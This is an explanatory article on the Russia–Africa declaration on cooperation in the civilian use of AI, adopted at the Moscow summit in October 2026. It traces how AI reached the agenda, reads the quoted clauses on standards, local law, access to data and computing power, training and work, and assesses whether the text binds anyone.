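# The Russia–Africa declaration on artificial intelligence of October 2026

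## What happened at the Moscow summit, and how did AI get on its agenda?

The third Russia–Africa summit took place in Moscow on 28 and 29 October 2026. On the second day, Russian and African leaders adopted a declaration on cooperation in the civilian use of artificial intelligence (AI), separate from the summit's general political declaration. Neither of the two earlier summits, in Sochi in 2019 and St Petersburg in 2023, produced a document devoted to AI.

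Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, chaired the sessions with Évariste Ndayishimiye, the president of Burundi and then chair of the African Union (AU), the organisation of African states based in Addis Ababa. The AU chair passes from one head of state to another each year. The AU's highest body is the Assembly of heads of state and government, which held its 39th ordinary session on 14–15 February 2026, according to *African Union Summit* (2026), an analysis by PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute. The AU Commission, the executive body, handles day-to-day business with a permanent staff headed by its own chairperson, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf. Ndayishimiye and Youssouf both represented the AU in Moscow.

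Between summits, Russia and the African states run their relations through the Russia–Africa Partnership Forum, a standing framework. The summit is its highest-level meeting, ministers hold conferences between summits, and a permanent secretariat keeps the work going. In 2023 a Russian ambassador-at-large, Oleg Ozerov, headed the secretariat, IntelliNews reported. The similarly named Russia–Africa Economic and Humanitarian Forum is a separate programme of panels, exhibition stands and business deals that ran alongside the Moscow summit.

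Delegations from 48 of Africa's 54 countries came to Moscow, and about two dozen countries sent high-level officials, according to *Putin’s African ties* (2026), an overview by The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet independent of the state. (The African Union counts 55 members because it includes the Sahrawi Republic, which Russia does not recognise.) *3rd Russia-Africa Summit adopts declaration calling for multipolar world order, expanded cooperation* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives the same total and reports that 22 countries were represented by their heads of state. The two accounts are broadly consistent, since prime ministers and vice-presidents are also high-level officials.

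The Xinhua and The Insider reports confirm each other less than they appear to, because Xinhua credits its numbers to the Kremlin and the same numbers were circulating before the delegations arrived. Life.ru's *Участие в саммите «Россия — Африка» подтвердили 48 стран* (2026) reported that Putin's foreign-policy aide, Yuri Ushakov, announced on 26 October that 48 of 54 states had confirmed their attendance. Inforos' *Названо число участников саммита Россия* (2026) added that 22 would come "at the highest level", which in Russian diplomatic usage normally means the head of state. Both figures are therefore the host's, first as a forecast and then as a result. There is no particular reason to doubt them, but neither Xinhua nor The Insider offers its own headcount.

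Ushakov told reporters on the second day that the summit had many opponents in the West and that they had tried to talk some leaders out of going, according to RIA Novosti's *На Западе было много противников саммита Россия — Африка, сообщил Ушаков* (2026). Russian officials had made much the same complaint three years earlier. In March 2023, before the St Petersburg summit, Ozerov accused Western states of "outright blackmail" against African governments that cooperated with Russia, IntelliNews reported. Western governments may well have lobbied against attendance, but the claim comes from the host both times, and it lets the host present high attendance as a victory and blame others for absences.

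### Three documents, and one word that misled

The leaders adopted three main documents:

- the final declaration, a general political text of 101 points;
- the AI declaration;
- the action plan of the Russia–Africa Partnership Forum for 2027–2029.

The Insider published this list after the event, citing a statement from the Egyptian presidency. Ushakov had given the same list three days earlier. Delegations also signed dozens of other documents in Moscow, but the summit as a whole endorsed only these three.

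The final declaration and the AI declaration are easy to confuse, partly because both cover AI. AI is a fairly minor item in the final declaration, a long text about a multipolar world order, sanctions and seats on the UN Security Council. Xinhua's article lists AI among that declaration's priorities, alongside digital technologies, science, education, healthcare and cultural exchange, but does not mention that the leaders had adopted a second declaration on AI alone.

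Russian headlines caused a separate confusion about whether the AI document was an agreement or a declaration. RIA Novosti's *Ушаков рассказал о соглашении по ИИ по итогам саммита "Россия — Африка"* (2026), published on 26 October, uses the word "agreement" (*soglashenie*) in its headline and opens with the news that the parties would sign it. The automatic AI summary at the top of the page has the same wording. Two paragraphs further down, however, Ushakov is quoted as saying, "The second, separate declaration is on cooperation in the field of artificial intelligence."

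The word "agreement" reappeared on the night the declaration was adopted. In *Россия и страны Африки заключили соглашение о сотрудничестве в сфере ИИ*, a bulletin that Izvestia put online at 21:03 Moscow time, Odinokov (2026) wrote in the headline that Russia and the African countries had "concluded an agreement" and in the summary that their leaders had adopted a declaration. Fifteen minutes later, Prime's *Россия и Африка договорились укреплять сотрудничество в сфере ИИ* (2026) correctly called the document a declaration but described the parties as "signing" it.

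An agreement, in the legal sense, is a text that binds states, which normally sign it and often ratify it afterwards. A declaration sets down positions and intentions that the participants share, and leaders can adopt one at a plenary session without signing it. Nothing in these reports points to a binding AI treaty. The only AI item on both Ushakov's list and The Insider's is a declaration. Any headline from those days that mentions an "agreement" is referring to this declaration.

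Most of the early detail about the AI declaration reached the public through outlets close to the Russian state. The state agency RIA Novosti's report on the adoption, *Россия и Африка договорились укреплять сотрудничество в области ИИ* (2026), ends with the disclosure that the agency was the information partner of the summit and the forum. Prime, a business news agency, belongs to the same state media group. The websites of Izvestia and Life.ru carry a notice that Russia's Ministry of Digital Development helps to finance them, which is relevant to their coverage of digital cooperation. These ties don't make a date or a quotation wrong, and the outlets are usable sources for what Ushakov or Putin said, but the same sentence in several of them is closer to one source than to several.

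### How AI reached the agenda

The relationship got its structure in 2019, when participants at Sochi founded the Partnership Forum and Russia and the AU concluded a memorandum of understanding. There was no separate text on AI at that time. The two sides were still working through the memorandum in the summer of 2026.

The St Petersburg summit in July 2023 came closer to the subject. Besides their general declaration, the leaders adopted a separate one on information security. In Russian diplomacy, this term is wider than cybersecurity because it covers the hostile use of information as well as attacks on networks. The organisers of the Moscow summit therefore had a model for a separate declaration on a single digital topic, although the 2026 declaration was about cooperation on a technology rather than threats.

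More important for AI, the St Petersburg summit also created the conferences at which Russian and African ministers meet between summits. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the First Ministerial Conference of the Russia-Africa Partnership Forum* (2024) describes the new format as a coordinating mechanism for carrying out what the heads of state have decided. The first conference took place on 9–10 November 2024 at Sirius University in Sochi, with more than 1,500 people attending. In their joint statement, the ministers mentioned AI and the Continental AI Strategy, which the AU had adopted earlier that year.

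Sochi also had working sessions on digital matters. Andrey Maslov, director of the Center for African Studies at HSE University in Moscow, moderated three of them. One dealt with capacity building in e-governance, according to HSE University's *Center for African Studies participated in the First Ministerial Conference*. This means training officials and institutions to run public services online. Russia was already offering this kind of digital help in 2024, and it has more to do with tax portals and registries than with AI models.

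A year later, AI had almost dropped out of the coverage. The second ministerial conference, and the first on African soil, ended in Cairo on 20 December 2025, according to Ahram Online's *Russia–Africa ministerial conference in Egypt reaffirms equitable partnerships, multilateral reform* (2025). ATNews' *Russia and Africa to Strengthen Cooperation in Trade and Environmental Protection*, citing the Russian foreign ministry, reports that 52 African states and eight regional bodies took part. The fullest press account of the joint statement, *Russia lays groundwork for next Africa summit* in Tanzania's The Citizen, quotes the ministers on sovereign equality, Security Council reform and the lifting of sanctions, and also covers minerals, energy and a UN convention on tax. It does not mention AI. The full statement may include a line on AI that reporters left out, but the subject did not make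 news in Cairo.

Many details of the summit were still unsettled at that stage. The Citizen expected it to take place in St Petersburg in July. According to ATNews, the ministers' action plan ran from 2026 to 2029, but the plan that the leaders adopted in Moscow starts later. The later start makes sense because the plan from the earlier St Petersburg summit covered 2023 to 2026, and the new one begins when that one ends.

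In the first half of 2026, Russian officials mostly talked about subjects other than AI when describing the coming summit. Putin told newly accredited ambassadors on 15 January that preparations were starting, and spoke of political, economic and humanitarian contacts (Interfax, *Third Russia-Africa summit to take place this year*, 2026). On 29 April, answering a question about the worsening situation in Mali, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, presented the summit as a place to discuss trade, investment and culture, and security "to a lesser extent" (Interfax, *Peskov*, 2026). AI did appear in plans for the business programme, the Economic and Humanitarian Forum. Nigeria's BusinessDay reported that officials expected the forum to produce practical initiatives in manufacturing, education, pharmaceuticals, digital services and AI, among other sectors.

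The AU Commission and Russia held their own consultations on 7 July 2026, when Youssouf received the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, in Addis Ababa. Dawan Africa (2026) reported that they went over the 2019 memorandum and the expiring action plan and began to prepare a new framework for cooperation. *AU, Russia deepen ties ahead of third Russia–Africa Summit*, an article on the joint statement in Kenya's The Eastleigh Voice, lists agreements on yearly political consultations, closer coordination with the African members of the Security Council, help against the Ebola outbreaks in Congo and Uganda, and trade within the African free trade area. Again, AI is not mentioned, though this would have been a natural place to announce it if it was on its way to becoming the subject of one of the summit's three main texts. As with Cairo, however, the source is a news story about a statement,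 and the full text may contain more.

On 20 August AI finally appeared in an official list of priorities for the summit, though still only as part of digitalisation. Interfax's *Substantial set of intergovt documents, deals planned to be signed* (2026) quotes Maria Zakharova, the spokesperson of the Russian foreign ministry, as naming peaceful nuclear power, independent payment systems, food security and "digitalization, including the adoption of artificial intelligence". Zakharova promised a substantial package of interstate documents and commercial contracts, but in Interfax's account she did not announce a declaration on AI.

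On 26 October, two days before the summit opened, Ushakov announced that the leaders would adopt three documents, one of them on AI. A little over two months earlier, AI had only shared one item on a public list of four. The negotiators must have had the text more or less ready by the time of the announcement, since 48 delegations could not have drafted a joint declaration in two days.

It is hard to tell from this record which side wanted the separate text. A Russian initiative seems likelier, because the people who named AI in connection with the summit during 2026 were Russian (the organisers, then Zakharova, then Ushakov), and press accounts of the meetings in Cairo and Addis Ababa that produced joint statements do not mention it. This is only a guess, since governments rarely negotiate declarations in public. The 2024 ministerial statement included the Continental AI Strategy, which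 suggests that African officials also had an interest in getting AI into the joint texts, on terms the AU had already settled for itself.

### Putin's offer

On the first day in Moscow, the hosts set out the argument that AI was to fit into. Putin called cooperation for the sake of sovereign development the core idea of the summit and the forum, according to RIA Novosti's *Путин назвал стержневую идею форума "Россия — Африка"* (2026). According to The Insider's summary of his speech that day, he accused Western countries of trying to keep Africa economically dependent and load it with new debt, and said Russia was ready to transfer technology and build up production on the continent.

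The Russian foreign ministry had applied the same reasoning to AI that morning. It warned that Africa should not become a raw-material appendage of the new AI economy or a free storeroom of data for those who train their models on it, according to Prime's *Африка не должна стать сырьевым придатком экономики ИИ, заявили в МИД* (2026). The first half of the warning applies to AI an old complaint about African trade, that the continent exports its resources and buys back the finished goods. The second half is specific to AI. Developers train models on very large collections of text, speech and images, and a country whose people supply this material may get nothing for it and then have to pay for the product. The ministry was describing a real problem for African governments, but it was also making a sales pitch for Russia as a supplier that would behave differently, and the warning contains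 no evidence that Russia would.

The summit's central events were two plenary sessions on 29 October, as RT's *Ушаков* (2026) had announced. Late that morning, RIA Novosti's *Россия помогает странам Африки внедрять цифровые сервисы, заявил Путин* (2026) reported Putin's claim that Russia was already helping African countries introduce advanced digital services. His remarks on AI followed shortly after one o'clock, and Life.ru's *Путин предложил странам Африки вместе развивать ИИ-технологии* (2026) has the longest version. Putin told the African leaders that Russia was ready to develop AI with them, and recalled that they had discussed it in some detail at the exhibition the day before. He added that he very much counted on both sides using their competitive advantages and moving ahead together in promising fields.

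The offer lacks detail. The quoted remarks include no sum of money, named AI model, data centre or date, and Putin did not say in them which advantages he had in mind on either side. The phrase about going down "this path" sounds like a reply to another speaker. If it was, it is unclear who had raised AI and what they had asked for, because neither Life.ru nor RT's *Путин* (2026), which carries the same opening words, mentions another speaker.

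Putin was more specific about education and training. By his figure, some 40,000 students from African countries are studying in Russia, and Moscow is expanding its courses for foreign civil servants, including on the digitalisation of public administration, The Insider reports. Neither is strictly an AI programme, but Russia can actually run training courses. Russian outlets reported that evening that the AI declaration's aims include joint education and capacity building, meaning training and institutional help that let a country do the work itself.

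Youssouf, the AU Commission's chairperson, also addressed the plenary. According to The Insider's summary, he said African states want to develop local industry and get access to international capital, and he called for more African seats on the Security Council. The summary doesn't mention AI.

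## What does the declaration say?

The Kremlin published the AI declaration on its website on the evening of 29 October, under the title "Declaration on cooperation in the civilian application of artificial intelligence technologies". Between 21:13 and 22:11 Moscow time, RIA Novosti ran six short reports on it, each quoting a different passage. Prime quoted a seventh. A close reading has to rely on these seven excerpts, which show how the leaders worded seven positions but not what else the text contains or how its clauses are ordered.

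Confirming that all seven come from the AI declaration takes some care. RIA Novosti linked its quotations to a page on the Kremlin's site, but The Insider linked the same page for a pledge on frozen state assets from the final declaration, so the link alone doesn't show which document a quotation comes from. RIA Novosti explicitly attributed the passages on standards, local law, training and the digital divide to the AI declaration. Prime treated the statement of shared aims and the passage on access to resources as parts of the same document as the passages on standards and local law.

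The source of the passage on work is the least certain, because RIA Novosti attributed it only to the declaration of the third summit, which could mean either text. But Sputnik's Chinese-language service quoted it and the standards clause as coming from one declaration, so it very probably belongs to the AI text as well. Sputnik, the Russian state's news outlet for foreign audiences, belongs to the same state media group as RIA Novosti and Prime, but this matters less than usual because all three were copying from a published document, so anyone could catch an invented quotation.

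Declarations like this one grade their positions by the opening verb, and news reports tend to blur the grades.

| Subject | Opening words in Russian | Exact translation |
|---|---|---|
| Shared aim | *podtverzhdaya obshcheye stremleniye* | "confirming the shared aspiration" |
| Standards and markets | *podderzhivayem* | "we support" |
| Local law | *otmechayem vazhnost* | "we note the importance" |
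| Data, computing power and other resources | *otstaivayem* | "we stand up for" |
| Digital divide and sovereign capabilities | *privetstvuyem* | "we welcome" |
| Work and skills | *podcherkivayem* | "we emphasise" |
| Training | *obyazuyemsya vesti rabotu* | "we undertake to carry out work" |

Only the training clause opens with a promise, and its legal weight is a separate matter.

### Equal partners and civilian use

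In the preamble, where leaders set out their motives before their positions, they confirm a shared aspiration to strengthen "equal and mutually beneficial cooperation" between Russia and Africa in information and communication technologies, including AI. RIA Novosti cut the words between "We" and "confirming", where a declaration normally names the people adopting it.

The Russian word for "equal", *ravnopravnoye*, means equal in rights or standing. It concerns how the partners treat each other, not how much each contributes. Suppose a Russian company and Zambia's agriculture ministry built a phone app that recognises crop diseases from photographs. Equal standing would give the ministry a say in what the app collects and who keeps the pictures. Mutual benefit would mean the company also gains, perhaps through a fee or by using the photographs to improve its model. The two principles can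 conflict over the use of those photographs, and the preamble is too general to resolve this.

Information and communication technologies include computers, networks, phones and the software that runs on them, so the aim is wider than AI. Building an online tax portal with no AI in it would count as cooperation under this wording. That suits Russia, which was already offering African governments help with digital public services in 2024. Prime described the whole document as a declaration on cooperation in digital technologies and innovation, which is broader than its actual title.

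The title also limits the declaration to civilian use. The word "civilian" does not appear in any of the seven passages, so it has to be read in its ordinary sense of anything outside the armed forces and their operations. The passages cover subjects that fit this meaning well enough, including jobs, universities, consumer protection and courses for civil servants.

In the title, "civilian" describes *primeneniye*, "application" or "use". On this wording, whether a system is civilian depends on what people use it for, not on the technology itself. If a transport ministry used a program that counts vehicles in satellite images to plan a ring road, that would be civilian use, but an army using the same program to track a convoy would not be. Police work is harder to classify. Most people would call a police force a civilian body, so a face-recognition network run by an interior ministry could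 count as civilian use unless another part of the text excludes it.

Russian industry uses "civilian" differently. The Alliance for AI, an association of Russian developers, worked with the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control, a state agency, on a set of ethical principles for companies that sell AI abroad. According to the Alliance's *Declaration on responsible export of AI technologies and software based on them*, these principles apply "only to civilian developments". In that document, a product is civilian if its developer designed it to be, even if an army later acquires it. The industry declaration is not one of the summit's documents, and none of the seven passages refers to it, but an African buyer could easily come across both declarations and assume that "civilian" means the same thing in each.

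### Standards, testing and fair access to markets

In the standards clause, the leaders support working out "compatible and non-discriminatory approaches" to standards, technical requirements, evaluation methods and risk management, according to RIA Novosti. They also support fair access to markets and making AI products from different suppliers work together.

A standard is an agreed description of how to build, document or test something. Technical requirements are conditions a particular product must meet, such as encrypting the data it stores. Evaluation methods are tests of what a model can do and how often it goes wrong. Risk management means working out what harm a system could cause, reducing it before launch and watching for it afterwards.

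"Compatible" is a weaker requirement than "common", because two countries with compatible approaches can keep different rules as long as a test done in one is usable in the other. "Non-discriminatory" means that the rules don't depend on where the supplier comes from. For example, if Senegal's health ministry wanted software that reads chest X-rays, under a non-discriminatory approach it would set one accuracy test, preferably on images of Senegalese patients, and apply it to Russian, Chinese and French products on the same terms. If its approach were also compatible with Côte d'Ivoire's, a product that passed in Dakar would not have to repeat all its testing in Abidjan.

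That would be good practice for any buyer. It would also appeal to Russian companies, which sanctions and political distrust shut out of many markets, because buyers couldn't exclude them for being Russian. The clause would also apply to a Kenyan start-up trying to sell in Russia. The quoted sentence doesn't specify whose markets should open or what would make access to them fair. A government that wanted to keep foreign suppliers out of sensitive systems, such as its voter register, would have to decide whether that counts as discrimination or ordinary caution.

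In the Russian text of the declaration, the leaders support approaches to standards schemes and technical requirements, which leaves room for every country to write its own. In Sputnik's Chinese version, they support formulating the schemes and requirements themselves. The Russian is the better guide because it is the wording the Kremlin published.

The declaration mentions transparency and explainability in a parenthesis attached to the word "standards". Transparency means that people can see the relevant facts about a system. Explainability means that someone can give an understandable reason for what the system did. People usually want an explanation of how a model got from a question to an answer, which is hard to provide because even developers can't fully trace the workings of a large model. The Russian text refers to something more modest, the transparency and explainability of a model's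 "input and output data".

"Input data" could mean the data that developers train a model on or the data that users feed into the finished product. The second reading looks likelier, because the clause on resources uses a separate term for training data, *obuchayushchiye massivy dannykh*. The practical difference is large. If a bank in Accra used a model to decide on loans and turned a woman down, a standard of this kind would, under the likelier reading, let her see which facts about her went into the model and what score came out, with both explained in plain terms. She could spot a wrong income figure, but she might not learn why the model gave that income so much weight or whose loan histories the developer had trained it on.

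The clause also includes interoperability, the ability of systems from different suppliers to work together. This is possibly one of the most useful items in the sentence for a poorer state, because it protects the buyer against any supplier, including a Russian one. If the Senegalese X-ray software stores its results in an open format that other programs can read, the ministry can replace the supplier after five years and keep its records. If the software uses a proprietary format, switching becomes expensive and the supplier can raise the price.

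### Whose law applies

The leaders "note the importance" of AI developers and suppliers complying with the laws of the countries where their technologies are used, RIA Novosti reported. This wording is very mild, but the agency presented it in one headline as a call on developers to obey the law. The longer headline on the same page, that Russia and Africa consider compliance important, is closer to the declaration's wording.

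The clause still has some substance. It applies the law of the country where the AI is used, wherever the company is based or its servers are located. It also covers both developers and suppliers, which matters because one company often trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it. Suppose a bank in Nairobi buys a customer-service chatbot from a Russian firm that runs it on servers in a third country. Under this principle, Kenyan data-protection law would govern what the firm does with the customers' messages, and the firm couldn't answer a complaint by pointing to Russian law.

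According to RIA Novosti's paraphrase, the leaders gave first importance to compliance in four areas, each of which covers a different kind of dispute:

- Intellectual property is mostly about training material, such as a developer copying a Nigerian publisher's novels to train a model without paying.
- Data protection concerns personal information, like the Nairobi bank's messages.
- Consumer protection would cover a seller who promises that a health chatbot can diagnose malaria when it can't.
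- Information security is the widest of them, since the Russian term also covers hostile content.

The last item gives governments a good deal of room, because national law determines what the principle covers. A state that defines critical reporting as a threat to its information security could use it to demand that a chatbot refuse questions about an opposition leader, while another could use it to make a supplier fix a security hole.

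The clause gives African governments leverage mainly where they have laws to enforce. A country with no data-protection act gains nothing extra from a supplier's promise to obey local law. The clause also helps Moscow at home, where it has argued for years with foreign internet companies over whether they must follow Russian rules. The idea isn't new to Russian diplomacy, since the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes Russia, have also called for AI governance under national regulatory frameworks.

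### Data, computing power and self-reliance

The declaration's strongest language about the outside world is in the passage that only Prime quoted. In it, the leaders stand up for "non-discriminatory, equal and mutually beneficial access" by each state to the basic resources needed to develop, deploy and use AI. The Russian verb, *otstaivayem*, is used for defending a position or a right against someone who disputes it.

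The resources listed are the exchange of knowledge, training data, computing power, and combined packages of hardware and software, such as a server delivered with an AI system already installed. The list ends with "other technological components", so it is open-ended. Computing power means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and it is probably the resource most African states would find hardest to provide for themselves. Developing, deploying and using AI require very different amounts of it. Training a leading model takes a vast number of specialised chips, while running a small existing model may take a single good server.

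For example, a university in Kampala might want to rent time on advanced chips in a foreign data centre to train a model on Ugandan medical records. Another country's government might require a licence for such rentals, and grant it quickly to European universities but slowly or never to Ugandan ones. The clause would ask for equal access, meaning the same terms for both. Russia has a direct interest in the same principle because the United States and its allies restrict sales of advanced chips to it. The quoted sentence names no country that blocks access, but a reader in Moscow would take it to refer to these countries.

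The declaration gives states the right of access, but private companies own most of the world's AI chips and many of the best datasets. A government can lift a ban on sales more easily than it can make a company sell at a price Uganda can afford. If "non-discriminatory" means only that no licensing rule blocks a sale, the university in Kampala may be allowed to buy chips and data but unable to pay for them.

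"Mutually beneficial access" is an odd phrase here, because access normally benefits the one who gets it. It most likely means that the side giving access should receive something in return. For chips, this is simply a price. For training data, it is more sensitive. The morning before, the Russian foreign ministry had warned that Africa must not become a free storeroom of data for other people's models. The access clause gives each state, Russia included, a claim on training data as long as the exchange benefits both sides, so it does not rule out foreign use of African data. A Russian developer could cite it to request recordings of spoken Hausa, and the Nigerian side could cite it to ask what Nigeria would get in return.

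The Insider's summary of the AI declaration mentions equal and fair access to "safe" AI technologies. None of the seven quoted passages contains the word "safe", so the summary probably draws on a part of the text that RIA Novosti and Prime did not quote. What the leaders mean by safe AI is therefore unclear. The closest topics in the quoted passages are risk management and information security.

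The declaration's language is milder on cooperation between Russia and Africa. According to RIA Novosti, the leaders "welcome practical cooperation" between them to help overcome the digital divide and technological inequality, strengthen "sovereign capabilities" in AI and make states more self-reliant in technology. The word "welcome" implies that the cooperation is already under way or expected, and the passage doesn't start a new project.

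The digital divide is the gap between people and countries with good access to digital technology and those without it. The goal in the Russian text is to overcome this divide, which is more ambitious than narrowing it, but the leaders merely welcome cooperation that *helps* towards this. A sovereign AI capability is a state's own data, computing power, models and skilled people for AI. Technological self-reliance is a wider aim because it would also cover the networks and power supply that AI systems need.

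One way to tell whether a project builds such a capability is to ask whether it could continue without the foreign supplier. Suppose Ethiopia wants an assistant that answers farmers' questions in Amharic. A Russian company could run it on its own computers while the ministry of agriculture pays a yearly subscription. Alternatively, Ethiopian engineers could take an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, adapt it with Amharic texts and keep it on a server in Addis Ababa. Farmers might notice no difference at first, but if the Russian company closed or fell out with the government, the subscription version would stop, while the other could carry on. Both versions are practical cooperation and would help with the digital divide, but only the one in Addis Ababa does much for sovereignty.

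The leaders named three means: exchanging experience, joint programmes and help with capacity building. All three mostly involve people and know-how, and the list doesn't mention chips, data centres or money. It begins with "including", so other means are possible. In the access clause, the leaders demand computing power for every state from the world in general, but their examples of what Russia and African states do together are cheaper to provide.

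### Training and work

The leaders make only one promise in the seven passages. As quoted by RIA Novosti, they "undertake to carry out work on increasing efforts" to train people and develop human capital in AI. Human capital means the skills and knowledge that people bring to their work.

Despite the strong verb, the leaders undertake only to work on increasing their training efforts, which is weaker than undertaking to increase them, and they set no target for the number of people trained. A single new course could arguably satisfy this, and it is hard to imagine how anyone would show that a government had failed to do it.

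RIA Novosti's paraphrase of the rest is more concrete. It lists wider cooperation between universities, academic exchanges and joint degree or study programmes. It also lists further training for civil servants, researchers, teachers and specialists in "priority sectors", which the agency doesn't name, and multilingual materials for teaching and for the general public. The agency reports that the countries will do these things, but this is its own wording, and the commitments in the declaration may be weaker or stronger.

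Russia could begin this part sooner than anything else in the seven passages. It already takes tens of thousands of African students and runs courses on digital administration for foreign officials, as Putin told the summit. A first project might, for example, be a six-week course for tax inspectors in Madagascar whose office had bought a program that flags suspicious returns. The inspectors would learn what information the program uses, how often it flags honest taxpayers and when to overrule it. The aim is modest, but officials who learned to question a supplier's product would be better prepared to choose the next one.

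RIA Novosti's report does not specify which languages "multilingual" covers. Translating a Russian textbook into French and English would fit the term and serve people who already study in those languages. A course in Malagasy would reach inspectors in their first language, but it would take far more work because somebody would first have to settle on words for ideas such as "training data".

In the passage on work, the leaders emphasise that AI "should" contribute to decent working conditions, good new jobs, equal opportunities, higher productivity and wider human capabilities. The Russian *dolzhno* can mean "should" or "must", and Sputnik used the Chinese equivalent of "should". RIA Novosti's introduction describes the countries as "aiming" for these outcomes, which sounds more like a plan than the declaration's wording does.

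The declaration uses the phrase "decent conditions of work". This is slightly narrower than "decent work", a term the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, uses for productive work with fair pay, safety, social protection and rights. In AI, working conditions matter for the people machines might replace and also for the workers developers rely on to label images and sort disturbing texts so that models can learn from them. Many of these workers live in African cities. Decent conditions for them would include a living wage and medical help for those the material harms.

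The leaders list the goals in this passage without ranking them, although the goals can conflict. For example, a hypothetical call centre in Tunis with 200 employees could double its productivity with an AI system that drafts answers, letting each employee handle twice as many customers. If the number of customers stays the same, the company needs only 100 employees, and meeting the goal of good new jobs depends on someone creating them elsewhere.

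The leaders partly answer this in the second half of the passage, where they say they want training, retraining and further qualification to accompany the introduction of AI, along with digital literacy and "critical thinking skills". Retraining prepares people for a different job, so a call-centre worker might move to checking the system's answers or to bookkeeping. Further qualification makes people better at the job they have. Digital literacy is the ability to use digital tools competently, and critical thinking here means judging whether to believe what the tools produce. The Tunis worker needs critical thinking when the system drafts a confident but wrong reply about a refund, as does a voter who receives a faked recording of a candidate. Its inclusion is a little surprising, because some of the governments that adopted the text tolerate very little criticism of themselves.

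The passage ends with the general development of *obshchestvennykh blag*, literally "public goods". In economics, these are things that everyone can use and no one can easily be kept from using, like street lighting or an openly published dictionary. Sputnik's translation is closer to the vaguer "public welfare". A freely available collection of Wolof recordings would fit the literal meaning well, because any developer in Senegal could build on it.

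### AI in the final declaration

Xinhua reported that the final declaration also lists AI among its priorities. This shows that the leaders want to cooperate on AI, but reveals little about how. Xinhua's report doesn't quote the passage, so it can't be used to compare the passage's verbs with those in the AI declaration.

Two other positions from the summit could be mistaken for parts of the AI declaration. RIA Novosti reports that Russia and the African states will defend the UN's central role in international information security, and attributes this to the declaration on the results of the summit, most likely the final one. The Insider reports that in the summit's closing statements the parties agreed to counter terrorist groups' use of new technologies. Either position could cover AI, but neither outlet mentions AI in that context, and neither position appears in the quoted passages of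 the AI declaration.

The two texts overlap most clearly in the term "information security", which appears in reports on both. The AI declaration lists it among the areas where companies should follow the law of the country in which their product is used, so each government decides what it requires. An official who wanted to make an AI supplier remove content would look to this clause. The position that RIA Novosti reported separately is about relations between states, with the UN at the centre. Its commitment on the UN would be more relevant to a diplomat negotiating rules on cyberattacks in New York.

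## What does it oblige anyone to do, and how would it be carried out?

The AI declaration almost certainly creates no legal duty for any government. It is a political text, and its results will depend on the plans, budgets and contracts that Russian and African officials later draw up to carry it out.

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever they call it. The parties must carry it out in good faith. If one of them doesn't, the others can demand that it end the breach and repair the damage, and can take it to an international court if both sides have accepted that court's authority. Ignoring a political declaration may lose a government some goodwill, but it doesn't break the law.

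The title "declaration" doesn't by itself settle whether the document is legally binding. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has twice ruled on documents that didn't look like treaties. In 1978 it found that a joint communiqué by the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey did not commit Turkey to let Greece bring their dispute over the Aegean seabed to the court unilaterally. In 1994 it found that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were binding, although Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to conclude a treaty. Both times the judges looked at what the text committed the parties to and the circumstances in which they had drawn it up.

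Both the wording and the circumstances of the AI declaration make it look political rather than legally binding. In most of the quoted passages, the leaders support, welcome or note something, so there is no obligation to breach. Only the training promise opens with a verb suited to a treaty, and it is too vague for a judge to enforce. Putin told the plenary session that the leaders would approve a declaration on partnership in using AI, RIA Novosti reported that morning, and he did not describe it as a treaty. If a participating state registered the text with the UN as a treaty or sent it to parliament for ratification, that would be a reason to reconsider.

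A political declaration can still be useful. A civil servant in Lusaka can cite it when asking the finance ministry for money, and a diplomat can reuse its wording in a UN resolution.

### Four provisions, five questions

One way to see how much a provision demands is to ask who must act, what they must do, by when, with what money, and who checks. The table applies these questions to the published wording of four provisions.

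| Provision | Who must act? | What must they do? | By when? | With what money? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Russia and the African states jointly | Work on increasing their efforts | No date | No sum or payer | Nobody named |
| Standards | The same | Support working out compatible approaches | No date | No sum or payer | Nobody named |
| Market access | The same; no market named | Support fair access | No date | No sum or payer | Nobody named |
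| Sovereign AI capabilities | The same | Welcome practical cooperation | No date | No sum or payer | Nobody named |

The last three columns could change if an unquoted clause deals with funding or reporting. A funding clause seems unlikely, because a sum of money would have made an easy headline and none of the Russian agencies' seven reports on the text mentioned one.

For comparison, suppose Russia's digital ministry and Ghana's communications ministry agreed to train 200 Ghanaian officials by December 2028. Russia would pay for tuition and Ghana for travel, and a joint committee would publish the numbers each year. All five questions would then have an answer. The declaration's training provision commits everyone jointly, so no single ministry or university has failed if nothing happens.

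There is a similar gap on standards, because the quoted sentence assigns no task to the national standards bodies, such as Rosstandart in Russia, that would naturally do the work. Supporting compatible approaches could mean sending engineers to a joint committee for three years, or only voting for a supportive paragraph at the UN.

Market access is harder still, because some of the governments can't grant it alone. Russia sets its import tariffs and many of its technical rules for goods jointly with the other members of the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union of former Soviet states. Many African states also belong to customs unions. If Rwanda wanted to cut the duty on Russian servers, it would have to deal with its partners in the East African Community. Software sold over the internet mostly avoids tariffs, but it is subject to procurement rules and data laws, which each country writes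 for itself. An enforceable promise would have to specify which of these barriers would be lowered and for whom.

The provision on sovereign AI capabilities is the least demanding of the four, since a state can welcome cooperation without taking part in any. It would probably also be the most expensive to carry out, because a state that wants its own models and computing power needs someone to pay for chips, electricity and engineers' salaries year after year.

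### The action plan and the people behind it

Most of the practical work would fall under the action plan for 2027–2029. Putin told reporters after the summit that the plan contains an extensive list of concrete tasks, including some for carrying out the summit's decisions, according to RIA Novosti's *Россия и страны Африки утвердили план действий до 2029 года* (2026). The AI declaration is one of those decisions, so any AI projects ought to appear in the plan. But the example Putin gave was increasing trade and improving its mix of goods, as Telyashev reported for the state broadcaster's news site in *Путин: Россия и страны Африки согласовали трехлетний план действий* (2026).

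Ndayishimiye, speaking beside Putin as AU chair, said the summit was meant to get past political declarations and general commitments. He wanted the plan to include priority projects with funding mechanisms, timetables, responsible institutions and indicators for judging the results, and he said the participants had agreed to move to such programmes. Sall (2026), the Senegalese press agency's correspondent in Moscow, reported his remarks in *Le sommet Russie-Afrique s'achève sur l'adoption d'un plan d'action triennal de coopération*.

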